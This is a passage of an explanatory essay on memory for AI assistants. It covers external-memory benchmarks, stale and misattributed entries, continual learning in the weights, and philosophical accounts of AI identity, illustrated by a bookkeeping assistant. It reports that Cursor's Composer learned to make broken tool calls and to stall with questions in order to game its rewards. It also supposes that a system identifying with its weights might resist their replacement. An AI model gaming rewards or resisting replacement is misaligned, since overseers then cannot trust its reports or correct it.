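External memory helped most in web search, where a single task can produce more than 120,000 tokens. He and colleagues also report gains in formal reasoning, but the table shows them for only some of the search-based systems. The physics set has just 20 tasks, so a ten-point difference is two tasks. In shopping and travel, the history is much shorter, at about 41,000 tokens, and exact details matter. The researchers suggest that compressed or rearranged entries are harder for a model to use than the original record, and that nobody has trained the model and the memory system to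 work together. GPT-5-mini was also slower with an external memory, averaging between 90 and 133 seconds per subtask, compared with 74 with the full history.

An agent can remember some of what it needs and still have a low completion rate. With the full history, GPT-5-mini got 58% of the individual purchases right but completed only 1% of the bundles. If the six purchases in a bundle were independent, it would complete about 4% of them (0.58⁶), so the need to get all six right could account for much of the drop. The stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 79% of purchases right and completed 12% of the bundles, compared with a predicted 24%. The assumption of independence is crude, because an early mistake changes which later products are compatible.

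The travel tasks provide the best evidence that retrieval is only part of the problem. He et al. gave an agent the full history, so nothing could go missing from a store, and grouped requests by the length of the chain of earlier decisions they depended on. The agent satisfied 48% of requests with the shortest chains and 15% of those with the longest, even when it had met the earlier conditions in the chain. The longest chains come late in a task, when there is also more text in the context window, so the result doesn't separate weak reasoning from the general difficulty of long contexts.

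How much a memory helps also depends heavily on the model that uses it. *Harness the Memory* (2026) reran the travel tasks with Qwen3-8B, a small model, and the benchmark's own keyword search. The agent satisfied 3.8% of the travellers' requests, compared with 45% for GPT-5-mini with the same kind of memory. In He and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 satisfied 89% with the full history, but between 12% and 47% when it relied on one of four external memories. It still didn't complete any travel tasks. More recent models may do better.

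Unlike the older tests, which measure recall, *MemoryArena* measures action, but it doesn't include a version of the agent with no memory, so it is hard to tell how much of a score is due to memory. For the accounts, a fair test would be to run the February close twice, with and without the entry about euros. If the ledger came out the same both times, the entry would have made no difference, even if the assistant could quote it perfectly.

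### Entries that are out of date

OpenAI acknowledges that saved memories tended to go stale. In its example, a user who has returned from Singapore asks for takeaway suggestions, and ChatGPT recommends places in Singapore. In remarks quoted by the technology news site Thurrott, OpenAI said that entries could also contradict one another. OpenAI designed a test of questions whose answers change with time, and ChatGPT's score rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1% in 2026, with about a quarter of replies still failing.

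Revising entries as time passes works for a trip with a known end date. It helps little when a supplier changes currency without warning, because nothing in the January entry indicates when it will stop being true. The assistant needs a new statement from the bookkeeper or some way to check the currency.

Merin and colleagues tested whether agents check. Their June 2026 benchmark has 161 tasks in which a returning customer, played by a language model, asks a restaurant assistant to make a booking, place an order or manage a membership. Earlier sessions contain preferences, unfinished business and contradictory updates. The assistant has 26 tools, including ones that look up the customer's current membership or order. A run succeeds only if the final database is correct, the reply answers the request, and the assistant called the expected tools in the right order.

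The researchers ran every task three times. The best model, Gemma4-31B, succeeded at least once on 78.3% of the tasks but all three times on only 47.8%. The figures were 75.2% and 44.7% for GPT-5.4-mini, and 67.7% and 32.9% for the weakest model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. A firm that closes its accounts every month should care more about the lower figure in each pair, because it needs the accounts to be right every month.

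Most failures involved missing tool calls, most often checks and lookups. The agents seemed to assume that the customer's situation hadn't changed since the earlier sessions. The prompt included instructions to treat past sessions as "background hints, not ground truth" and to verify anything that could have changed, but these weren't enough to prevent the failures.

The scoring is strict, since a run can fail for a missing check even when the booking is right. Merin and colleagues defend this by arguing that a skipped check may do damage in another situation. But they didn't run the same tasks without the earlier sessions, so the results don't show how many checks an agent would have skipped anyway. The models were also fairly small.

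### Entries about the wrong person, and errors that stay

There is less direct evidence about entries that the software attaches to the wrong person. The benchmarks above don't report these mistakes separately, although they could easily occur in *MemoryArena*'s travel tasks. An agent that confuses Rebecca's hotel with another traveller's will fail the request, but the score doesn't show why.

In Merin and colleagues' system, the language model that writes the database query has instructions to include the user's identifier every time. If it left the identifier out, a search by similarity alone could return another customer's session, because two people who ask about vegetarian restaurants produce similar vectors. Enforcing the restriction in the database would be safer. Even then, an identifier cannot distinguish between people who share an account. If the firm's owner and the bookkeeper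 share a login, the owner's preference for brief statements may shape the detailed reports that the bookkeeper needs. The system could also mix up the records of two suppliers with similar names, and a user identifier would not prevent this.

False entries are a problem because later work builds on them. In *MemoryArena*'s web searches, the harness stores the agent's predicted answer after each subtask, right or wrong, and supplies it as context for the next. *MemoryArena* reports that success fell as tasks went on, with every kind of memory. The paper interprets this as drift, in which small errors in the agent's picture of the task accumulate from one session to the next. That is plausible, but success would also fall if the later subtasks were harder.

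In commercial products, a false entry can survive the deletion of the conversation it came from, according to both OpenAI's and Anthropic's documentation. Claude's older daily summary dropped material from deleted chats, but the newer topic files keep their entries until the user deletes them individually. To remove a fact from ChatGPT completely, a user may have to delete it from the memory summary, the saved list, any chat that mentions it, uploaded files and connected apps. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to the fact less often but leaves the source in place.

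Suppose that in January the assistant wrongly stores that a second supplier bills in euros, when it actually bills in pounds. The bookkeeper notices something odd in the chat and deletes the chat, but the memory entry stays. In February the assistant treats the supplier's £2,500 invoice as €2,500, converts it and posts £2,150. By April the ledger contains several such conversions, so if the assistant checks its memory against the ledger, the two will agree. The bank statement is better evidence, because it shows that the supplier received £2,500 each time.

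## Learning from experience in the weights

An external memory leaves the weights unchanged, so the February assistant still depends on the note about the supplier's currency. Continual learning would remove this dependence by changing the weights, or other trained values, after deployment. Since 2025, several methods have done this with much less forgetting. But teaching a small model even twenty facts in sequence can still badly damage its other abilities.

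### Why companies freeze the weights

A company normally trains a model, tests it, and serves the same weights to everyone until the next release. One copy of the weights can answer thousands of customers, so a change made for one bookkeeper would affect all of them. The company's tests also apply only to the weights it tested. Training needs more memory and computation than answering requests, and it can destroy abilities the model already had. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, consider continual learning the most uncertain of the remaining gaps between current models and AGI, although they expect one ordinary breakthrough to be enough.

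Notes compensate for much of this, but some skills are hard to write down. After two years of matching payments to invoices, a bookkeeper may see at a glance that one payment covers two invoices minus a discount. She could write down a few rules, but much of her skill lies in how she weighs many small signs against one another. A model with only her rules would have to work through them again every month, and they would take up space in its context window. The essay *Continual Learning* similarly distinguishes storing experiences from learning from them, which involves generalising to new cases. A model can easily store the supplier's currency in a note, but it has to learn how to recognise unusual payments.

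### How new training overwrites old abilities

Training measures a model's errors with a number called the loss. The gradient gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so training moves the weights θ a small step the opposite way:

θ ← θ − η ∇*L*_new(θ)

Here η is the step size and *L*_new is the loss on the new material. This loss contains no information about earlier tasks. If an old ability uses some of the same weights, the step still changes them.

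A model with just two weights is enough to show the problem. Suppose it gives each invoice a score, where 0 means "enter the sum as it stands" and 1 means "convert it from euros":

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂

The input *x*₁ is 1 for every invoice, and *x*₂ is 1 only for invoices from the supplier that bills in euros. Both weights start at 0, so every invoice scores 0, which is correct for ordinary invoices but wrong for the supplier's. To correct this, the developer trains on the supplier's invoice with the loss (*w*₁ + *w*₂ − 1)². The gradient is −2 for each weight, and a step of size 0.25 raises both to 0.5. The supplier's invoice now scores 1. But *x*₁ is also 1 for ordinary invoices, so their score has risen from 0 to 0.5, halfway to a conversion. The weights (0, 1) would have handled both kinds of invoice, but nothing in the training step favoured them.

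Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on new material. Developers can largely avoid it by mixing old examples with the new ones, a method called replay. But they then have to store the old material and train on it again, and the amount grows with every new task.

### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed a remedy that doesn't replay the old examples while the network learns the new task. Their method, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), adds a penalty to the loss:

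*L*(θ) = *L*_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ *F*ᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

The first term rewards learning the new task. In the second, θ*ᵢ is the value of weight *i* after the old task, so the squared difference measures how far the weight has moved. *F*ᵢ, taken from the Fisher information, estimates how much the old task depends on that weight. The constant λ sets the importance of the old task relative to the new one. The penalty acts like springs that pull the weights back toward their old values, with stiffer springs on the weights that matter more to the old task.

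In the invoice example, *x*₂ was never 1 in the old material, so *F*₂ is 0 and only *w*₁ has a spring. Training then ends with the weights at (0, 1), which gives the right score for both kinds of invoice. Equally stiff springs would do worse, because with λ = 2 and both *F* values set to 1, each weight would end at one-third, and the supplier's invoice would score 0.67 and an ordinary one 0.33.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues found the same pattern in a network that learned to recognise handwritten digits, with the pixels shuffled differently for each task. With plain training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. Penalising changes to every weight equally protected those tasks but left too little freedom to learn the new one, while EWC did well on both. The researchers also trained agents on ten Atari games in turn. Each game counted for up to one point, which meant human-level play. Without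 EWC, the total stayed below 1 because the agent never learned to play more than one game. With EWC, it learned several. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Loke, Quadri and colleagues, 2025), a replication with the same title as the original paper, confirmed on digit tasks that EWC greatly reduces forgetting but makes the network slightly worse at learning new tasks.

This is harder to apply to a language model, whose "old task" is nearly everything it can do. Estimating *F* would require examples that represent all those abilities. The penalty also treats each weight separately, although abilities depend on combinations of weights.

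### Adapters, and twenty facts in sequence

Another approach is to train far fewer values. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a weight matrix *W* and adds a correction made from two thin matrices:

*W*′ = *W* + (α/*r*) *BA*

The rank *r* is the narrow dimension of *B* and *A*, and α is a fixed scale. If *W* is 8192 × 8192 and *r* is 16, then *B* is 8192 × 16 and *A* is 16 × 8192. Together they have 262,144 trained values, about 0.4% as many as the 67.1 million values in *W*. The developer can store this correction, called an adapter, as a separate file or merge it into *W*, and it lasts across sessions either way.

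Training fewer values doesn't by itself prevent forgetting. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment much like the euro case. They wrote twenty invented facts into Qwen3-4B, a small open model, one at a time. One fact was that "Zorvathine" is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. For each fact, they trained a rank-16 adapter and merged it into the weights before starting the next.

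They compared two kinds of training material. One repeated the same statement in two fixed formats, and the other had 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact. Strict grading required the right answer to the question, while lenient grading also accepted a reply that only stated the relevant fact. After a single write with repeated statements, lenient scores were 26 to 28 percentage points higher than strict ones, so the model could often recite a fact without being able to use it. Varied examples reduced the gap to 3 or 4 points. After training on repeated statements, the accounts assistant might state that the supplier bills in euros and still post £4,000.

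After twenty writes using repeated statements, the model correctly answered only 1% of questions about the first nineteen facts. When the writes used varied examples instead, it correctly answered 46%. Results were similar for a second set of facts, at 2.9% and 36.8%.

How well the model retained a fact depended mainly on how later facts were taught. O'Neill and colleagues trained one fact into a model and then ten more. When they taught the later ten with repeated statements, the model answered 8–9% of questions about the first fact, compared with 44–48% when they used varied examples. How they taught the first fact made no clear difference.

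Some of these forgotten facts may be inaccessible rather than erased. In 54 cases, the model failed every question about a fact after training on repeated statements, yet a median of 69% of the original increase in the statement's log-probability remained. Most of the wrong answers contained material from a fact written later. The researchers point out that this doesn't show that anyone could recover the lost facts.

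The damage extended beyond the nineteen facts. After twenty writes with varied examples, the model's score on a mixed test of mathematics, general knowledge and following formats fell from 81.0% to 62.3%. Its score on questions that required it to apply or combine a new fact in its prompt also fell, from 83.3% to 73.9%. An assistant that learned this way might therefore become worse at using its notes.

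The models were small, and the facts were deliberately strange and mostly contradicted what the model had learned, so an ordinary fact about a supplier might be easier to add. Repeated statements also produced larger changes to the weights, which may explain part of their poor result. Keeping successive adapters' corrections closer to right angles to each other hardly helped, raising accuracy only from 44.4% to 46.7% on questions that required applying or combining facts.

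### Updating a few memory slots

Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, tried to separate new knowledge from old by changing only a small, relevant part of the network. They used a 1.3-billion-parameter model with one of its ordinary layers replaced by a memory layer of a million slots, each with a trained key and value. For each token, the layer's four heads each use a lookup similar to attention to draw on the 32 best-matching slots. Unlike a file of notes, the memory is part of the network, and training can change it.

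Many slots serve general purposes such as grammar, so training all the slots that a new fact activates would still cause forgetting. Lin and colleagues therefore scored each slot with a formula from document search:

score(*i*) = (share of memory accesses that go to slot *i* on the new material) × log[(|*B*| + 1) / (*b*ᵢ + 1)]

|*B*| is the number of batches of ordinary text used for comparison, and *b*ᵢ is the number of those in which the model accessed slot *i*. The score is high when the new material uses a slot often and ordinary text rarely does. Suppose one slot receives 0.4% of the accesses and appears in 900 of 1,000 ordinary batches, while another receives 0.2% and appears in four. Their scores are about 0.0004 and 0.0106. The second slot scores 25 times higher despite getting half as much use. Training then changes only the values of the top-scoring slots and leaves the rest of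 the network frozen.

To test this, Lin and colleagues taught models 1,000 trivia facts in sequence, with sparse memory training updating 500 slots at a time. To measure forgetting, they used NaturalQuestions, a separate question-answering test. Scores fell by 89% after training all the weights, 71% with LoRA, and 11% with sparse memory training, which taught the new facts at least as well. They chose the best settings for each method separately, including the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into updates. Sparse training still caused less forgetting when the methods used the same optimiser.

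The changes last across sessions because the slots are part of the saved weights. The main limitations are the small model and the special layer, which most existing models don't have. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) addresses the second limitation by adding memory layers to pretrained models. It again finds minimal forgetting, while training all the weights taught the model little and severely damaged its mathematical reasoning.

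### Training while reading

Some methods change the weights during a single session to handle a long text. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, built a transformer whose attention covers only the latest 8,000 or so tokens. To retain something from earlier text, the model practises predicting each next token as it reads, and updates part of itself after every batch of about 1,000 tokens:

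*W*ᵢ = *W*ᵢ₋₁ − η × average of ∇ℓₜ(*W*ᵢ₋₁) over batch *i*

ℓₜ is the error in predicting token *t*. Only some of the feedforward layers, which process each token's vector separately, change in this way, and only in the last quarter of the network. Each updated block also has a second feedforward layer that stays fixed, to protect what the model learned in its original training. That training prepares the starting weights *W*₀ by rewarding weights that predict well after such updates.

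A 3-billion-parameter model using test-time training predicted the next token in a 128,000-token text slightly better on average than a model with full attention, and ran 2.7 times faster. But it recovered exact details poorly. In a test of finding a passkey hidden in a text of that length, full attention scored 0.99 and test-time training scored 0.06. Test-time training seems to compress the general content of the text and lose individual items.

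This trade-off suits the accounts poorly. If the bookkeeper's remark is more than 8,000 tokens back when the supplier's second invoice arrives, attention can no longer reach it. The assistant then has only what the gradient step stored in the feedforward layers, and the passkey result suggests that this may not include the currency. In this form, test-time training allows a longer session but doesn't carry the weight changes into the next one, which starts again from *W*₀. The assistant in February therefore has nothing from January.

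In *Nested Learning* (2025), Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, mostly at Google, propose models whose parts learn at many different speeds. They note that a standard transformer has two extremes: attention that responds to every new token, and feedforward layers that never change after training. Their "continuum memory system" replaces the fixed layers with a chain of blocks that update at different intervals, for example every 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens. Blocks that update often adapt quickly but soon lose what they learned, while slower blocks retain it longer. If an update overwrites something in a fast block, a slower one may still have it and can pass it back through the fast block's starting values.

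The Hope model combines this system with a component that learns how to update itself. Behrouz and colleagues report promising results in learning new languages, answering questions about new documents and handling long texts. Their explanation of why Hope should forget less is plausible, but a fact mentioned only once might barely change the slow blocks. Hope could carry the euro fact into February only if the operator saved the changed blocks at the end of January's session. The operator would also have to decide whether to save one copy for all customers or one for each.

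### A model as its own teacher

Among the strongest results of 2026 are methods that use a model's ability to learn from its context. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, run the same model in two roles. The teacher receives a question *x* and an expert's answer *c*, while the student receives only the question. The student writes its own answer, and training moves its token probabilities towards the teacher's:

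*L*(θ) = KL(π_θ(· | *x*) ‖ π(· | *x*, *c*))

KL divergence measures how different two probability distributions are. The method worked better with the two distributions swapped. Training on answers that the student writes is called on-policy learning, and earlier work had linked it to less forgetting. The teacher also answers in a similar way to the original model, so the weights don't have to change much to match it.

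In one test, Qwen2.5-7B had to choose the correct call to a software tool. It solved 42% of the problems alone and all of them when its prompt included an expert's answer to the same problem. A store of old notes can't normally supply that answer. Training is meant to let the model solve new problems without the expert's help. When a single model learned science questions, tool use and medical reasoning in sequence, self-distillation improved each skill, and the model kept the earlier ones. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model lost each skill once training moved to the next.

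Shenfeld and colleagues also used articles to teach the model about natural disasters that happened in 2025, after its training data ended. The indirect questions, such as one about which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, didn't mention the articles' facts directly.

| Method | Fully correct answers | Indirect questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| No new training | 0% | 0% |
| Further training on the articles' text | 9% | 7% |
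| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| Retrieval that always supplies the right article | 91% | 100% |

Self-distillation did almost as well as perfect retrieval. It used about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning, took four times as long, and still caused some forgetting. The student also sometimes copied the teacher's opening phrases, such as "Based on the text", though only the teacher had a text.

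O'Neill and colleagues found the opposite ranking. After twenty writes, their on-policy versions of self-distillation retained 27% and 31% of the earlier facts, compared with 46% for ordinary fine-tuning on varied examples. Model size may be part of the explanation. Shenfeld and colleagues found that self-distillation did worse than fine-tuning on science questions with a 3-billion-parameter model, but four points better at 7 billion and seven points better at 14 billion. O'Neill and colleagues used a 4-billion-parameter model. Their model also learned facts one at a time, and the teacher for each write was a model that earlier writes had already changed. The better results for self-distillation may therefore not carry over to an assistant that learns from one remark after another. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) examines further failures of self-distillation,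 in mathematics rather than in learning new facts.

Real users rarely supply expert answers, but their replies often reveal mistakes. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the user's next message *o* to judge each token *y*ᵢ of the model's previous answer:

*A*ᵢ = log[π(*y*ᵢ | *x*, *o*, *y*₍before *i*₎) / π(*y*ᵢ | *x*, *y*₍before *i*₎)]

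Suppose the assistant enters £4,000 and the bookkeeper replies that the supplier bills in euros. If the probability of the token for pounds was 0.90 without her reply in context and is 0.09 with it, *A*ᵢ is log(0.1), or about −2.3. Training makes that token less likely next time. An unrelated reply hardly changes the probabilities, so it has little effect on the weights.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 real conversations. Its score rose from 83.9% to 85.0% on following instructions and from 62.5% to 63.3% on a knowledge test. These gains are modest, but the model made them without human ratings, and its score did not fall on any of the main tests. The smaller Qwen3-4B's score on hard mathematics and coding questions fell from 9.0% to 7.8%.

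### A product that learns from its users

At least one widely used product already updates its weights from use. Cursor, which makes AI tools for programmers, trains its coding model, Composer, on users' behaviour. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues say in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can release an improved version as often as every five hours. RL, or reinforcement learning, is training that makes rewarded behaviour more likely.

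Each round has four steps:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' work with the current version.
2. Software turns the users' responses into rewards.
3. Training adjusts all the weights.
4. The company tests the new version and releases it if there is no significant decline.

In a comparison between versions of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. Cursor reported these figures itself, but they come from real use.

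Learning from use also produced unwanted behaviour. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, so the model learned to avoid a penalty by making broken calls on tasks it would probably fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, because the reward didn't penalise code it hadn't written. Engineers corrected both problems by changing the rewards.

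Composer probably wouldn't learn the euro fact this way. The rewards are so noisy that training needs large batches to make progress, and one remark would have almost no influence among billions of tokens. The updates make Composer a better programming tool but don't give it a memory of each user's business. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini store personal details in external memory instead of in the weights.

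### One set of weights or an adapter for each customer

If a company wanted the weights to remember personal details as well, it would have to decide whose weights to change. If it trains one shared model on every customer's sessions, the system remains a single model, and a skill learned from one firm can help another. But the model may also learn from one firm that a certain supplier bills in euros, when the same supplier bills a second firm in pounds. The assistant would then treat the second firm's £4,000 invoice as €4,000 and record it as £3,440. When the second firm's bookkeeper corrects the error, the next update moves the weights the other way, and the model may forget that the supplier bills the first firm in euros.

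Kleine Buening and colleagues trained a model on its interactions with a simulated user. After 250 interactions, the user's preferred style changed to its opposite, and the model quickly adapted. This is desirable when one person changes their mind, but if two customers sharing a model disagree, it might follow whichever one it learned from last.

*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) tries to limit each lesson to the conditions in which it applies. The condition for the euro fact would be "when working for this firm", so someone would need to tell the model which firm it was working for. The fact would still be in weights that serve everyone, so a competitor might be able to extract the names of the firm's suppliers, and there would be no separate entry to delete. O'Neill and colleagues' result on log-probabilities suggests that a model that stops giving a fact may still retain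 traces of it.

The alternative is one adapter per customer. Only the first firm's adapter learns about the euros, and deleting that adapter removes the fact. Storage is manageable but not trivial. A large model might have 560 matrices to adapt. If each were 8192 × 8192, a rank-16 adapter would have about 147 million values, or 294 MB at two bytes each. Adapters for 100,000 firms would take up about 29 TB.

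Training a model on one person's conversations can quickly adapt its style. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' simulations, judges preferred the adapted model to the original in over 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions and over 95% after 200. But at one invoice a month, the model would need more than four years to get 50 chances to learn the supplier's currency. The company could generate varied examples from a single remark, as O'Neill and colleagues did, but would then face the forgetting they found as more facts were added. When the supplier switches to dollars in March, the update should teach the model the new currency without erasing the one used in January.

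Separate adapters would also make each customer's version of the system increasingly different, so after a year thousands of firms would be using different models under one name. Cursor can test each new version of Composer before release, but testing every customer's adapter as thoroughly would be much more expensive. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users could steer a continually learning model towards unsafe behaviour. A separate adapter would limit the harm to one customer but make it harder for anyone else to notice. Each adapter is made for one particular set of weights, so a new base model would normally need a new adapter trained from saved records.

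As a compromise, Cursor is exploring versions of Composer tailored to particular organisations or types of work. For now, it makes more sense to train general skills into shared weights and keep a supplier's currency in a note. A skill benefits from many people's experience, while the currency is private, may change, and has to be exactly right.

A firm's own adapter wouldn't necessarily make its assistant less unified, because every instance could use it. The conflict returns when several instances learn at once. Suppose the bookkeeper tells one instance about the euros while the owner tells another that the firm now uses the exchange rate on the payment date. Both updates start from the same adapter. The software could merge them, but the changes might interfere with each other. It could apply them in sequence, but the second might weaken the first. If it kept two separate versions, one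 would contain the currency and the other the exchange-rate rule, and the next euro invoice needs both. With a shared file of notes, the software would only have to add two lines.

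## What stays the same when the model is replaced or the agent is copied

If a firm uses an accounts assistant for a year, most of the assistant's parts will probably change. The provider may retire the model, the firm may move to another company's product, or the owner and the bookkeeper may each want a copy. Whether the firm still has the same assistant afterwards depends on what counts as the assistant. Philosophers disagree about this even when a user only opens a new chat. Engineers have started to build software around one of the possible answers.

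### Five candidates

Two printed copies of a novel have the same text but are two objects. Philosophers call the first kind of sameness qualitative and the second numerical. Software is easy to copy exactly, so two assistants can be alike in every detail and still be two. The question is what would make the assistant in December numerically the same one that the bookkeeper instructed in January. There are at least five candidates:

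- the weights;
- the instance, which is one running use of those weights;
- the conversation thread, which is a chain of instances that inherit the same conversation;
- the character, which is a recognisable way of responding;
- the stored state (notes, instructions and unfinished tasks) together with the software that uses it.

The weights are the easiest candidate to identify, but a provider serves the same ones to thousands of firms. If the assistant were its weights, the firm and its competitors would all share one assistant, which would have the euro fact in one office and lack it in the next. Separate adapters for each customer would reduce this problem, but the big consumer assistants don't use them to store personal details. An instance ends with the session, so it is too short-lived to be a very useful candidate.

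### Chalmers and the memory thread

Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that users talk to virtual entities tied to conversation-based memory threads. An entity is virtual in this sense if it exists through software and can move between machines, like an online shopping basket.

Chalmers avoids the question of whether language models have minds by describing these entities as "quasi-agents". A system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as though it had the belief. He accepts that even simple systems meet this standard, since a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of a flat has quasi-beliefs about the flat.

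He reaches the thread by elimination, in steps that Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, sets out with long quotations:

1. The interlocutor isn't the model, because weights are only numbers and compute nothing until a machine runs them.
2. It isn't a hardware instance, meaning a copy of the model on particular chips. Those chips serve many conversations at once, and a conversation can move to other chips between messages without the user noticing.
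3. It isn't a virtual instance, meaning one use of a model that may move among chips. Software can switch to another model during a conversation, and this doesn't seem to destroy the interlocutor.

The thread survives all three objections. Chalmers defines it through a successor relation. If *I* is the instance that handled one message, then *I*′ is its successor if the software sends *I*'s conversation history, including the latest exchange, to *I*′ as its context. A thread is then a series

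*I*₁ → *I*₂ → *I*₃ → …

in which each instance is the successor of the one before, and an instance that handles two messages in a row is its own successor. When a safety check moves the bookkeeper's session from Opus 5.5 to Opus 5, the thread continues, because Opus 5 receives the transcript.

Chalmers compares this to the television series *Severance*, in which some employees have one set of memories at work and another at home. Each of these employees is one person if a person is a living body, but two if a person is a connected series of memories and other mental states. Chalmers leans towards the second, psychological view for both people and AI.

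Congdon objects that one could switch models at every token. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet could alternate tokens in a single reply, and he expects the result would be coherent, though he hasn't tried it. He concludes that threads, if they exist, last only one token. But Chalmers' definition is loose enough that successive instances don't have to use the same model, so the alternating reply still belongs to one thread.

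Congdon makes a better objection using the example of a user who abruptly tells the assistant to act as a Python interpreter and output only code. The history still passes from one instance to the next, so the thread continues, but almost nothing of the earlier interlocutor is left. He also complains that most of the argument would apply equally well to ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s.

The definition is also unclear about partial memory. If the February session receives only a note that the supplier bills in euros, it hasn't received January's conversation, so on a strict reading it starts a new thread. But compaction also replaces most of a conversation with a summary, and few people would say the bookkeeper gets a new interlocutor halfway through January's accounts. A defender of threads would need to explain how much history has to carry over for a thread to continue.

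Some philosophers think Chalmers was wrong to reject the virtual instance. *This Is So Claude!* (Loi, 2026) summarises Pierre Beckmann and Patrick Butlin's argument that attention carries organised information forward from token to token within one model. They argue that this gives a virtual instance a kind of psychological continuity, which a change of model breaks. Consistent with this, a second model can't use the first one's key-value cache. On their view, the bookkeeper has a new interlocutor after a fallback, even if the name on the screen stays the same.

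### Whether a transcript is enough

The philosopher Jonathan Birch (2025) thinks that the impression of talking to one persisting interlocutor is an illusion. Each step of a conversation is a separate event, and ten replies may come from ten copies of a model in ten data centres. Only a text record connects them. He compares a chatbot to a clinic where patients see a different doctor at every visit. Detailed notes help the next doctor, who is still a different person.

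Birch also describes a mixture of experts as a set of separately trained networks that each receive whole queries. The usual design doesn't work this way, but his argument doesn't depend on this claim, because different machines can handle successive messages whatever the model's design.

Keeling and Street (2026) give two replies in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*. The narrower one is that the clinic is a poor comparison, because two instances of one model are exact functional duplicates. A better analogy would be a second doctor with the same memories and dispositions as the first, who would plausibly continue the first one's mental life. They acknowledge that this reply doesn't obviously help when a router sends successive messages to different models.

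They also reply more broadly that Birch looks for the character in the wrong place. They argue that a character emerges in the conversation, as the user and the model each anticipate what the other will do, so it can continue even if several models take part. They rely on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of a "real pattern", a pattern that lets someone describe data without listing every detail. In the *Game of Life*, a computer simulation on a grid of cells, a "glider" is a shape that travels across the grid even though no individual cell moves. The glider is real in Dennett's sense because it makes the grid much easier to predict.

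A character's beliefs may be real in the same way. It is far easier to predict whether the assistant will convert the next invoice by supposing that it believes the supplier bills in euros than by calculating what billions of weights will do. By contrast, nobody needs to attribute beliefs to Wilson, the volleyball that a stranded man talks to in the film *Cast Away*, to predict what the ball will do.

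Easier prediction isn't enough to show that a character is a separate mind. Supposing that a player's Ruthless Queen dislikes bards also makes a game of *Dungeons & Dragons* easier to predict, but Keeling and Street don't count the queen as a separate mind, because the players' minds alone provide a simpler explanation. They argue that no equally good explanation of a conversation with a language model leaves out the character.

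They argue only that this is plausible, assuming Dennett is roughly right about minds, and they take no position on consciousness. Someone who thinks a belief must be a state inside one continuing system can reject the argument. The claim also has to be checked each time a new model takes over. If Opus 5 takes over and stops converting the supplier's invoices, the supposed belief no longer predicts anything, and there is less reason to say that the same character continued. The claim covers only a single conversation, so it doesn't imply that the January and February chats were with the same interlocutor.

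### Character from one conversation to the next

Loi asks what people recognise when they read an unfamiliar reply and call it "so Claude". They may only be noticing pet phrases or a popular stereotype. Or they may be noticing a fuller character, a set of tendencies in what the model picks out as important and how it develops an answer, which would show up even in tasks they haven't seen before. Loi compares this to recognising the guitarist David Gilmour from an unfamiliar solo.

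Nobody has shown that people can do this with Claude. Loi proposes tests in which readers grade replies without knowing their source, after researchers remove the brand name and the familiar phrases. If the readers' judgments still agreed and generalised to new tasks, a real character would be a good explanation.

Even then, character wouldn't be enough to identify an assistant. A new chat can have the same character without any of the old conversation, another model can imitate the character, and a single conversation can continue after the character changes. Beckmann and Butlin discuss a "model-persona" view, which treats all of a model's activity with the same persona as one candidate mind, even across separate instances. This view comes closest to a theory of one character that persists across chats, but it works only if personas occupy stable and distinct regions of the model's internal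 activity. Beckmann and Butlin consider the evidence for this preliminary.

People may still care about the character more than about whatever carries it. When OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o, users objected that they were losing something warmer and more familiar, and the company restored access. Loi cites a study of 1,482 public posts about the backlash, which found substantial evidence of both attachment and practical dependence, but acknowledges that this is far from decisive evidence that users were following a character in the full sense.

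### Several boundaries at once

There may be no single right answer to what stays the same. Douglas and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Artificial Self* that an AI system can coherently draw the boundary of its "self" in several ways. Loi lists the six they distinguish: the weights, an instance, a collective of instances, a lineage of successive models, a character, and a "scaffolded" system that includes the surrounding software.

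The choice could affect behaviour. A system that identifies with its weights might try to prevent their replacement, while one that identifies with a lineage could treat a new version as a stage in its own development. Douglas and colleagues told models to adopt different identity boundaries and found that this could change a model's behaviour as much as giving it different goals. In another experiment, models with one identity rated possible switches to others and tended to prefer coherent identities. In a third, a model's description of its own nature could shift with the assumptions of the person it was talking to, even when the conversation was about something else.

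A follow-up, *incoherent ai identities can also be stable*, extended the switching experiment and found that models could stably prefer even a contradictory identity from their instructions when offered a coherent one. The effect was weaker in more capable models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, but it didn't disappear. Stability in these tests may therefore partly reflect a tendency to stick with whatever the instructions contain.

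These experiments measure how models behave when given a description of themselves. As Loi notes, a boundary isn't the true one just because a model is willing to adopt it. An accounts assistant that calls itself a lineage has no better claim to be January's assistant than one that calls itself an instance.

### Three cases

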